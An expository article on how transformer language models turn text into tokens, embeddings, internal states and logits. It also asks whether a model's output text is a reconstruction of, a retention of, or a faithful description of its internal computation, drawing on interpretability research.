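# Whether a language model's tokens are a faithful readout of its internals

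## What would it mean for words to be a readout of a model's internal state?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text it has received to compute a probability for every token (usually a word or part of a word) that could come next, adds one token, and repeats the process. Each step involves a long calculation on lists of numbers. Users see the words but almost never the calculation, so it is natural to treat the words as a readout of it, as a driver treats a fuel gauge as a readout of the tank. Whether that is right depends on how the calculation runs and what "readout" means.

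Most widely used language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017, and they produce text one token at a time. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes alternatives, including diffusion models, which work on a whole stretch of text at once, and state-space models, which replace attention, one of the transformer's central operations, with a running summary of the sequence. The following account covers ordinary transformers.

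### From text to the next token

The program first cuts the text into tokens. A token is an item from the model's fixed vocabulary (a word, part of a word or a symbol), and the model handles it as a number. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* gives the example "The tokenizer rocks.", which splits into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. Each space belongs to the token after it. One token per character would make 20, which is slow and takes a lot of computation to process. One token per word would make only four, counting the full stop, but the vocabulary would then need an entry for every rare word.

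The usual way to build such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. Baptista and colleagues illustrate it on the string "abcababc". The most common pair, "ab", becomes "d", which gives "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which gives "ede". The procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens when run on large amounts of internet text. Most common words end up as a single token, while rarer ones remain split into several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

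This step loses nothing, since every merge can be reversed. But the model's units differ from the reader's. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, and "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can all have different numbers.

A token's number is only a label, so tokens 9906 and 9907 may have nothing in common except being adjacent in the vocabulary list. The model therefore uses the number to look up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table called the embedding matrix, W_E, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. According to Anthropic, 4,096 numbers per vector is a common size in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This vector, the token's embedding, enters the first layer. The model must also receive information about the token's position in the sequence, because the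 basic attention formula ignores order.

Each of a transformer's dozens of layers performs two operations. One of them, attention, moves information between positions in the text. At every position, the model computes three smaller vectors from the one it holds there: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query only with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and uses the matches to compute a weighted average of the corresponding values. It then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the vector at that position. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" as an example. The vector at "of" starts as the embedding of that preposition, and only attention can bring it information about the Colosseum.

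The other operation, the feed-forward computation, is a small neural network that processes each position separately, using the same parameters at every position. It can use information from other positions only if attention has already moved that information to the current one.

Both operations add their result to the existing vector, so after any layer, the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running series of vectors the residual stream. They think of it as a "communication channel" that does no processing of its own and that layers use to pass information to one another. A later layer can still cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding the negative. Researchers call the vector at one position after one layer an internal state,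 usually written h.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then chooses one token, either the most probable or a random draw from the probabilities, and appends it to the text. One such run through all the layers is a forward pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole cycle as

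Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the sequence of tokens after k rounds, M is the model together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means "append". The cycle ends when the chosen token is a special end marker. Tokens already in the sequence never change.

Taken literally, the formula has the model process the whole text afresh for every new token. In practice, the model stores the keys and values it has already computed in a key-value cache. In an example from a tutorial by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the text so far is "Time flies" and the next token is "fast". The keys and values at "Time" and "flies" don't change, because they don't depend on later tokens, so the model has to compute new ones only for "fast". The text is the same with or without the cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the model computes keys and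 values from the residual stream, so storing them makes generation faster but adds no information.

Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers, each of which outputs a residual-stream vector of 2,560 numbers. At a single position, the layers produce about 87,000 numbers in these vectors alone, and the model outputs one token.

### Three senses of "readout"

Words are a readout in the sense of *reconstruction* if someone who has the tokens can recover the model's internal states, by running the same model on them or by some other method. In the same way, someone who knows the rules of chess can recover every position in a game exactly from the written list of moves. Reconstruction depends heavily on what the person already has. Recovering the chess positions requires knowing the rules, and the counterpart of the rules is the model's parameters.

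A single move from the score, such as "knight to f3", shows a little about the position in which it was played: a knight was one move away from f3, and no piece of the same colour occupied that square. A huge number of positions fit that description. *Retention* is how much information about the internal state remains in the output alone. It can range from none to all of it, and it does not depend on whether a human reader would notice the information or know what to do with it.

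Neither a single chess move nor the complete score of the game shows why the player made that move. The player may have wanted to protect a pawn or set a trap, or may have copied the move from a book. If the player writes "I wanted to protect the pawn" in the margin, that claim about what produced the move may be true or false. Similarly, a text is a *faithful description* of a model's computation if its ordinary meaning correctly describes what produced the output.

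The different meanings of "readout" are easy to confuse. Tokens can allow somebody to recompute a model's internal states without explaining them, just as the record of a chess game allows a reader to replay a sacrifice without explaining why the player made it. Text can also omit nearly all of the numbers in those states without being misleading, because true explanations always omit nearly everything. "I added the tens before the units" might be a correct account of how a model did a sum, yet determine almost none of the 87,000 numbers at each position. And text can carry information about a state without describing it, as a blush does with a person's state of mind.

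### Plausible and faithful explanations

The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. Levy and colleagues, among others, now apply this distinction to the text of language models. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 volume on the foundations of mathematics by Harrington and colleagues. They also draw on *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), which separated descriptive from persuasive explanations.

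It is not hard to build a system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful. Suppose engineers add a component to a model that writes a short justification for each decision, and train it on justifications that people wrote. Its justifications will sound right because the training examples did, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an obviously bad one would at least make the judge suspicious.

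They argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

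It is less clear what counts as a model's "true reasoning process", and Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition in the field. They also found that many tests assume two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. That seems too strong, because two pupils can give the same answer to every sum in a book while one adds in columns and the other counts on fingers. A causal standard works better for text that a model produces about its own answer. Levy and colleagues adopt one in which a faithful explanation reflects the causal process that drives the output. If the text cites a clause in a contract as the ground for a conclusion, that clause must actually have led the model to that conclusion.

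A yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness would be of little use. An explanation is an approximation, so it will diverge from the process it describes on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will probably find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

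### The case for taking the words at face value

The everyday view is that a model says what it "thinks", one word at a time. This view has more support than specialists sometimes allow. A short, fully known calculation produces each token from the model's internal state, and the token then feeds into everything the model computes afterwards. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought often reads as a sensible series of steps, and models do better on hard problems when they have it. The models learned from text by people, who often write down their reasons. Levy and colleagues reject the everyday view but still consider it possible that training on ordinary language makes a model more likely to use words with their usual meanings.

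These points establish that the words depend on the computation and contribute to it, but not that they describe it. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person in a room who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets there is time to look at the board and add one word. The person would need good notes to reach the solution, but those notes might consist of bare results and private abbreviations, and an onlooker who took them for plain English could misunderstand the person's reasoning. The person might also write in plain English. Since the thought experiment allows either, we need evidence about actual models to tell whether their words describe their computation.

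Chat interfaces encourage the everyday view. They present a reply as one block of finished text and hide the repeated runs of the model that produced it, and Lincroft and colleagues observe that users form their picture of the system from its surface behaviour. The text on the screen may not be all that the model generated. For example, OpenAI bills its models' reasoning tokens as output but does not show them as part of the answer.

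Which sense of readout matters depends on the situation. An investigator who has the tokens of a harmful exchange and a copy of the model needs only reconstruction, because they can rerun the exchange and examine the model's internal numbers directly. A company that fears its model's replies may leak confidential material from the prompt has to worry about retention, whatever the replies appear to say. Someone who reads written reasoning to check whether a model is being honest, or whether its medical advice is based on the right symptoms, needs faithful description. That reader is in the weakest position of the three, because a fluent false account of a computation looks the same on the page as a true one. Levy and colleagues warn that the appearance of careful deliberation can raise trust without justifying it.

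## How does a token become a point, and does the point keep standing for that token?

Textbooks usually write the embedding lookup, a model's first operation on a token, as a multiplication by the matrix W_E. They represent the token as a "one-hot" vector x, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary: a 1 at the token's own number and a 0 everywhere else. The embedding is then

e = x W_E

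In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, each represented by two numbers, W_E has the rows (0.3, −1.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.1). The second token has the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by W_E gives zero times the first row, plus one times the second, plus zero times the third, which is (0.8, 0.5). In practice, the software skips the multiplication and copies the second row.

Real tables are much bigger. Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, or about 131 million numbers. Newer vocabularies are larger. OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models have 201,088 tokens, according to the company's documentation, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists 248,320 for the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B. At 4,096 numbers per token, a table for 248,320 tokens would hold about a billion numbers.

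The embedding lookup doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same row of the table in "river bank" and "bank loan". As long as no two rows are identical, the lookup also loses no information, because anyone who has the table can work back from an embedding to its token.

### Points that belong to no token

The numbers in an embedding can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions. The vocabulary occupies almost none of that space. A coordinate stored in 16 bits, a common format, can take about 65,000 values, so the number of possible vectors has nearly 20,000 digits. Llama-2-7B uses 32,000 of these vectors as embeddings, and the rest correspond to no token.

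The layers can still process vectors that match no row of the table, because they apply the same arithmetic to any list of 4,096 numbers. To make a soft prompt, an engineer puts a few extra vectors in front of a text's embeddings, keeps the model's parameters fixed, and gradually adjusts the extra vectors until the model does better at some task, such as sorting film reviews. The resulting vectors need not match any row of the table. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls an arbitrary input vector a soft token, in contrast to the discrete tokens of the vocabulary. A model can therefore receive an input that nobody could type exactly as text, and nothing guarantees that the nearest real tokens would have the same effect.

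Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave Llama-2-7B new points for whole words that its tokenizer splits into several tokens. They added entries for these words to the model's tables, deriving the new vectors from its own internal states and refining them in a short training run, without changing its existing parameters. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. Across three collections of text, it also needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens for the same material. The location of the new points affected accuracy, which fell to 47.3% on the Wikipedia text when the researchers instead started from the average of each word's token embeddings.

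### What distance and direction mean

Each token's point starts as a random vector, and training adjusts it to improve the model's predictions, so tokens that the model can treat alike tend to end up close together. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) reports that a token's nearest neighbours among the gpt-oss embeddings have similar meanings.

But the distance between two vectors reflects more than similarity of meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives the example of "boat", which is a kind of vehicle, a singular noun, a lower-case word and a rhyme for "coat". A model may need any of these facts to predict the next token, and plain distance doesn't separate them.

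Directions are sometimes easier to interpret. In word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Feucht and colleagues tried such sums with Llama-2-7B's internal states instead of its input embeddings. With the raw states, sums like "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" landed nearest to the right word 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they used the weights of certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention operation, to pick out the part of each state that concerns meaning. A different set of heads worked better for changes of form, such as turning "code" into "coding". The test was fairly lenient because the answer only had to be nearest among the words in the same exercise, not in the whole vocabulary. The results still suggest that directions carry meaning, but that a lot of unrelated information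 has to be removed first.

Many theories about language models also assume that the embeddings lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption in four open models. They counted the tokens within a distance r of each token's point as r increased. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the count should grow roughly in proportion to rᵈ, so doubling r on a flat sheet should roughly quadruple the count. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should then be roughly a straight line with slope d, and a sudden change of slope is evidence against smoothness.

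At a significance threshold of 0.001, the test rejected smoothness at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia-6.9B, 40 in Mistral-7B and 33 in Llemma-7B. That is only about one token in a thousand, but a surface that is smooth everywhere should have no such tokens. Passing the test does not show that a token's neighbourhood is smooth, and a surface with very sharp bends could fail it without being broken. Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B share a vocabulary but have quite different irregularities, which suggests that these depend on how a model was trained as well as on the language.

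Robinson and colleagues argue mathematically that models will respond less predictably to prompts that contain irregular tokens, but they don't test this experimentally. Their result does rule out treating the embedding space as a smooth map of meaning, where a small step away from a token always leads to a slightly different meaning.

### Tokens that mean almost nothing to the model

Some tokens have a row in the embedding table but rarely appeared in the model's training text. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to these "glitch tokens" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The most famous was " SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username. When users asked a model to repeat a glitch token, it could produce something unrelated. Finke recounts that Rumbelow found that the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings were glitch tokens.

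Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced the problem to developers building the vocabulary separately from the model, usually from a smaller dataset. If that dataset contains a forum where one user posts thousands of times, the username can become a token, even if the model's training text omits the forum. They counted a token as under-trained if a model gave it a probability below 1% when prompted to repeat it. GPT-J 6B, which combines GPT-2's vocabulary with different training data, had 200 such tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset for the vocabulary and the model, had ten. In most models, under-trained tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

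Land and Bartolo looked for suspect tokens by examining the vectors themselves. The right method depends on whether a model uses one table as both its embedding matrix and its unembedding matrix, W_U, or has two separate tables. Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma family, tie the matrices, so the same vector represents a token at the input and at the output. In untied models, such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each token has two vectors and therefore two points. Tying saves memory. In a small untied model that Kim (2026) trained for *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, the two tables hold about 77 million of the 169 million parameters. The saving matters less in large models, where the layers hold most of the parameters, and Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that tying is uncommon above 70 billion parameters.

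In an untied model, the training text affects a token's input vector only if the token appears in it. Otherwise the vector stays at its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, a slight pull on the parameters towards zero at every step. Very short vectors are therefore a sign of unused tokens. This sign is not available in a tied model, because every token's vector is used in scoring at every step. Training pushes the vectors of tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction, so Land and Bartolo looked for vectors that pointed the same way as those of tokens known to be unused. On OLMo, a model with public training data, their indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

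Newer models have glitch tokens too. Finke found about 936 very short vectors in gpt-oss, but nearly all belong to reserved special tokens or to fragments of characters, which ordinary text would not contain. When GPT-5, which uses the same family of tokenizers, was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to spell it.

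Tang and colleagues defined glitch tokens much more broadly. They asked ten open models to repeat every token in the vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Between 12% and 20% of tokens met this definition. Most of them probably still have meaning for the model, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The researchers then replaced the glitch tokens with other token sequences that spell the same text, which repaired 85% of them on average. The text was the same, but it now entered the model at points the model had learned more about.

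### How pieces merge into words

The opposite problem arises when a word has no token of its own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to put the word together after the lookup. The natural place to do this is the last piece, because attention can't reach later positions, and so only the last of the four has access to the whole word.

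Kaplan and colleagues found that this is where the word appears. In one experiment, they split words that Llama-2-7B normally handles as single tokens, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the internal state at the last piece with every embedding in the table. By layer 15, the nearest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases, meaning that the state at "ts" was closer to the point for "cats" than to the point for "ts". The original word also came out nearest for about 40% of words with a typing error, even though the correct spelling was not in the input.

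Words that always take several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. For these, the researchers took the internal state at the last token and inserted it as an embedding in a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. With states from around layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 23% of the words, no layer's state worked. The model may not represent those words as units, or the method may have failed to extract them.

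The model also relies on the merged representation. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked Llama-2-7B for their capitals, and it answered 88% correctly. When they deleted the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, in about 5% of layers, accuracy dropped to 41%. Deleting the same number of updates at random reduced it only to 74%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, have since located the start of the process more precisely. They used pairs of split words that share a piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama-2-7B reassembles "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. They ran the model on both words, copied the output of the second layer's attention at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and let the "error" run continue. Over 6,409 such pairs, this single replacement moved the late internal state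 on average 53% of the way towards a successful reconstruction of the other word. A similar replacement between ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

Other tests showed that attention brings a weak signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward computation combines it with what is already there. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they examined. The process took one to five layers in most models and five to ten in older designs that learn a separate vector for each position in the text. Longer words may also go through intermediate stages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word before the whole word.

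A failed merge affects the model's predictions. Llama-2-7B predicted sensible continuations such as "technology" after "ad" + "vanced", but after "advance" + "d" its predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter could measure success only for words that also exist as single tokens, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism assembles rare words and names.

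### How long a token stays recognisable

If the state at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word, it may no longer show which token was there. Feucht and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from an internal state. For every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they trained one set of probes to identify the token at the current position and others to identify its neighbours, using about 428,000 tokens of varied text. They tested the probes on names in factual prompts, such as "Star Wars", and on about 80,000 positions at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

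At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy on both the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other positions. The researchers call this effect "erasure", which may be too strong a word. Their probes were linear, so they could only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a state, and a more flexible probe might still have found the missing tokens.

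Single-token words remain recognisable for longer. Lys and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Gemma-2-2B, which has tied matrices, and recorded the five tokens closest to the internal state after each of its 26 layers. At first these usually included the input token. The next token became the more frequent match only around layer 17. The depth of this change varied by token. In one passage, the state at "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20, while the state at "into" matched no sensible word by layer 7. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) likewise found that deeper states, from about the eighth layer in its example, can no longer be interpreted through their nearest embeddings.

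One reason for the change is that a transformer uses the same vector both to give later positions information about the text so far and to predict the next token. Kim found that in a 12-layer model a probe could still identify the preceding token fairly well at layer 10 but much less well at layer 12. When Kim built models with separate sets of layers for the two jobs, the layers that stored context kept this information to the end, while those that made the prediction gradually lost it. These models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters, but the result suggests that information about the input fades largely because the prediction replaces it.

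A token is strictly a single point only at the input, where its vector is exactly its embedding. Models like GPT-2 add a vector for the token's position before the first layer, and in other designs the first attention operation begins to mix in information from earlier tokens. From then on, "bank" has a different vector in "river bank" than in "a loan from the bank". For some layers, the vector may stay close enough to the original embedding to identify the input token, but the nearest embedding doesn't show what the model has added since.

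## How do logits turn an internal state into scores for the next token?

By the last layer, the vector at the final position serves mainly to predict the next token. The model scores each token in the vocabulary by rescaling this vector and taking the dot product of the result with that token's row in the unembedding matrix W_U.

### A worked example

The rescaling step, normalisation, gives all states a similar size. A common version divides the d numbers in the state h by their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares), then multiplies each by a fixed factor learned in training. Doubling every number in h barely changes the result, so the scores depend on the direction of h but not on its length.

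The logit of token i is the dot product of its row wᵢ with the normalised state:

zᵢ = wᵢ · norm(h)

A dot product multiplies the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on, and adds up the results. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a version with an extra learned constant for each token, but many recent models leave it out. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

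pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a model has only four tokens and two numbers per vector, and its normalised state is (1, 0.5):

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
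|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.515 |
| dog | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 5.75 | 0.401 |
| car | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.042 |
| the | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.042 |

The state's direction is about 8 degrees from the row for "dog" and about 27 degrees from the row for "cat". "Cat" still has the higher logit because its row is longer, so the token with the highest logit is not always the one whose row is closest to the state's direction. "Car" and "the" have the same logit, −0.5, but from different sums, −1 + 0.5 and 0 − 0.5. The rows for "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions, so most changes to the state that raise one logit also raise the other.

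### Only differences count

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. If all four logits rise by 100, each exponential and their total are both multiplied by exp(100), and the factor cancels when we divide one by the other. Logits of 102, 101.75, 99.5 and 99.5 give exactly the probabilities in the table.

A logit of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, but the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The logit for "cat" is 0.25 higher than the logit for "dog", and exp(0.25) is about 1.28, so "cat" is about 1.28 times as probable as "dog", whatever the other tokens' logits are.

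A setting called temperature, T, stretches or shrinks these differences. The program divides every logit by T before it applies softmax:

| Temperature | cat | dog | car | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.374 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.401 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads probability to the rest, but the order stays the same. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal note that software usually handles that setting by picking the top token.

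Temperature is applied after the layers have finished. For a given text, the state and the logits are the same at every temperature, so the rise in the probability of "cat" from 0.515 to 0.617 does not mean that the model's confidence in it has increased.

### A score for a continuation, not for a claim

A logit scores a token as the next piece of a particular text, so a high probability does not necessarily mean a strong belief that the resulting statement is true. After "According to a popular myth, humans use only ten per cent of their", a good model gives "brains" a high score, although the claim is false.

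The reason is that in the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, describes perfect performance on that collection. If a passage occurs 100 times and a certain token follows it 30 times, the ideal probability for that token is 30%. Whether a statement is true affects these probabilities only to the extent that it affects what people write.

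Izzo compared these frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. For about a fifth of the test passages, which varied in length and frequency, the predictions matched the frequencies almost perfectly, differing by no more than about half a percentage point in the total probability of any set of tokens. For many other passages, the predictions were far from the frequencies. Later stages of training, which reward certain kinds of answer, move the scores further from raw frequencies, but the model is still scoring continuations.

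A token does not always stand for one idea. *Shorter tokens are more likely*, a LessWrong post, points out that a short token that begins several words receives their combined probability. Suppose one word has a token to itself and a 40% chance of coming next, while three other words have a 20% chance each and all begin with the token "un". "Un" gets 60% and ranks first, even though the first word is twice as likely as any of the others. A temperature of 0.5 is meant to favour the most likely option, but here it raises "un" to 69% and reduces the most likely word from 40% to 31%.

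### Why some predictions are impossible

Real vocabularies have many more tokens than the internal state has numbers. Llama-2-7B computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. This makes it possible to work back from the logits to the state, and also limits what the model can predict.

The four-word model has this problem. The text "From the garage came the purr of a" could well continue with "cat" or "car", but hardly with "dog" or "the", so the right prediction is close to an even split between "cat" and "car". Those two tokens get equal logits only if the state is a multiple of (1, 3). At (1, 3), both score 2, but "dog" scores 3. At (−1, −3), both score −2, but "the" scores 3. A longer state in either direction increases the gap, and at (0, 0) all four tokens tie. No state gives the right prediction, so better layers would not help.

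Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved the general version. Take a large number of contexts, N, and stack their final states into a matrix H with N rows and d columns. The logits for all the contexts then form the matrix

L = H W_Uᵀ

with N rows and V columns (the ᵀ means that W_U's rows become columns). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all its rows by scaling and adding. Each row of L is a weighted sum of the same d rows, namely those of W_Uᵀ, and the numbers in the state are the weights. So L has rank at most d, however many contexts it covers.

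Let A be the matrix of the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities in the same contexts. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the probabilities softmax produces, so the model is right in every context if and only if L equals A after adding some constant to each row. Adding these constants changes the rank by at most one. If d is smaller than the rank of A minus one, the model must get at least one context wrong, whatever its layers compute. Yang and colleagues called this limit the softmax bottleneck. They studied recurrent networks, an older design, but their proof concerns only the final step, which transformers share.

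### Does the limit matter in practice?

The proof matters only if A has a high rank, which nobody can check directly because the true probabilities of a language can't be computed. Yang and colleagues suspected that the rank is high because small changes in context shift the predictions in many ways. For example, "North" is likely to precede "Korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American domestic history. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all such shifts, because linguists should then have some idea of what those patterns are, but have none.

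They also tried a remedy, a model that computes several softmax distributions from several states and averages the probabilities. In the four-word example, averaging one distribution that favours "cat" with another that favours "car" gives the split that a single softmax can't produce. Averaging the states first would not help, because the result is just another state. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the change reduced perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 in a model with slightly fewer parameters. (A perplexity of 54 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 54 equally likely words.) This is a real gain, but averaging several softmaxes could help for reasons other than rank.

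Izzo's results count against the high-rank hypothesis. He took the actual next-token frequencies for about 84,000 passages and looked for the best-fitting logit matrix of rank 2,560, the state size of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The search could use any states and any unembedding matrix, with no layers to constrain them. The resulting matrix fitted the frequencies far better than even the largest trained Pythia model did. So on these passages the models fall well short of what their output layer allows, and most of their errors must have another cause. However, the low-rank matrix had an easier task, because it had to fit only these passages, whereas the models made about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would hold up on a much larger sample.

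More drastically, the bottleneck could prevent a token from ever ranking first. Suppose the row for "dog" in the example were (1, 0). This is 0.6 times the row for "cat" plus 0.2 times each of the rows for "car" and "the". The logit of "dog" would then always be the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it could never exceed the highest of them. Geometrically, the point for "dog" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. A program that always takes the top token could never produce "dog".

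Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no internal state could give the highest score. For each token, they looked for a state that would rank it first, starting with the token's own row of the output matrix. If another token scored higher, they moved the state across the boundary between the two and tried again. They checked unresolved cases with a slower, exact method. Only 13 models, all of them translation models, had unreachable tokens, which were mostly rare or meaningless items. None of the seven language models had any. For reachable tokens, the search shows that a suitable state exists, but not that the model's layers ever produce it.

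Even if no token is unreachable, many other constraints remain. Grivas and colleagues show that with four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. But most of the tokens in a ranking have almost no chance of appearing, so Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, asked whether a model can give the right probabilities to just the top m tokens. They proved that it can for fairly large m, even if W_U consists of random numbers, and their experiments with random and trained matrices supported this. Another LessWrong post, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, describes a small trained network that could put nearly all the probability on almost any chosen set of tokens.

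Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) worked out in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a state with at least 2k numbers can represent every even split among k tokens, like the one between "cat" and "car", provided that the rows of W_U are well placed. For example, 4,096 numbers would be enough for any even split among 2,048 tokens. Actual layers produce states that are slightly off, which raises the requirement, but it remains roughly proportional to k. Few sentences have thousands of equally good next words, so this result also suggests that the bottleneck rarely prevents a sensible prediction.

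### Possible is not the same as learnable

These results show that suitable states and matrices exist, but training also has to find them. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a state of two numbers is enough to give the top token its right probability, whatever the vocabulary size. If the rows of W_U are placed around a circle, every token can rank first, because a state pointing at a token gives it the highest score. But with 100,000 tokens on a circle of radius 1, the state would need a length of about 2.5 billion to score a token five logits above its neighbours. Normalisation keeps real states far shorter than that, and *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* uses this kind of limit to bound the logits a transformer can reach.

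Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does most of its harm during training. After each prediction, the training program compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next. This gives a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each logit should change. If the next word in the four-word example was "dog", the gradient is each token's probability minus 1 for "dog" and minus 0 for the others:

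(0.515, −0.599, 0.042, 0.042)

Training moves in the opposite direction, so it should raise "dog", lower "cat" and slightly lower the other two. To pass this feedback on to the layers, the program multiplies it by W_U, which reduces the four numbers to two, (0.088, −0.300). In a real model, this step can reduce a hundred thousand or more numbers to a few thousand, and every layer learns only from those.

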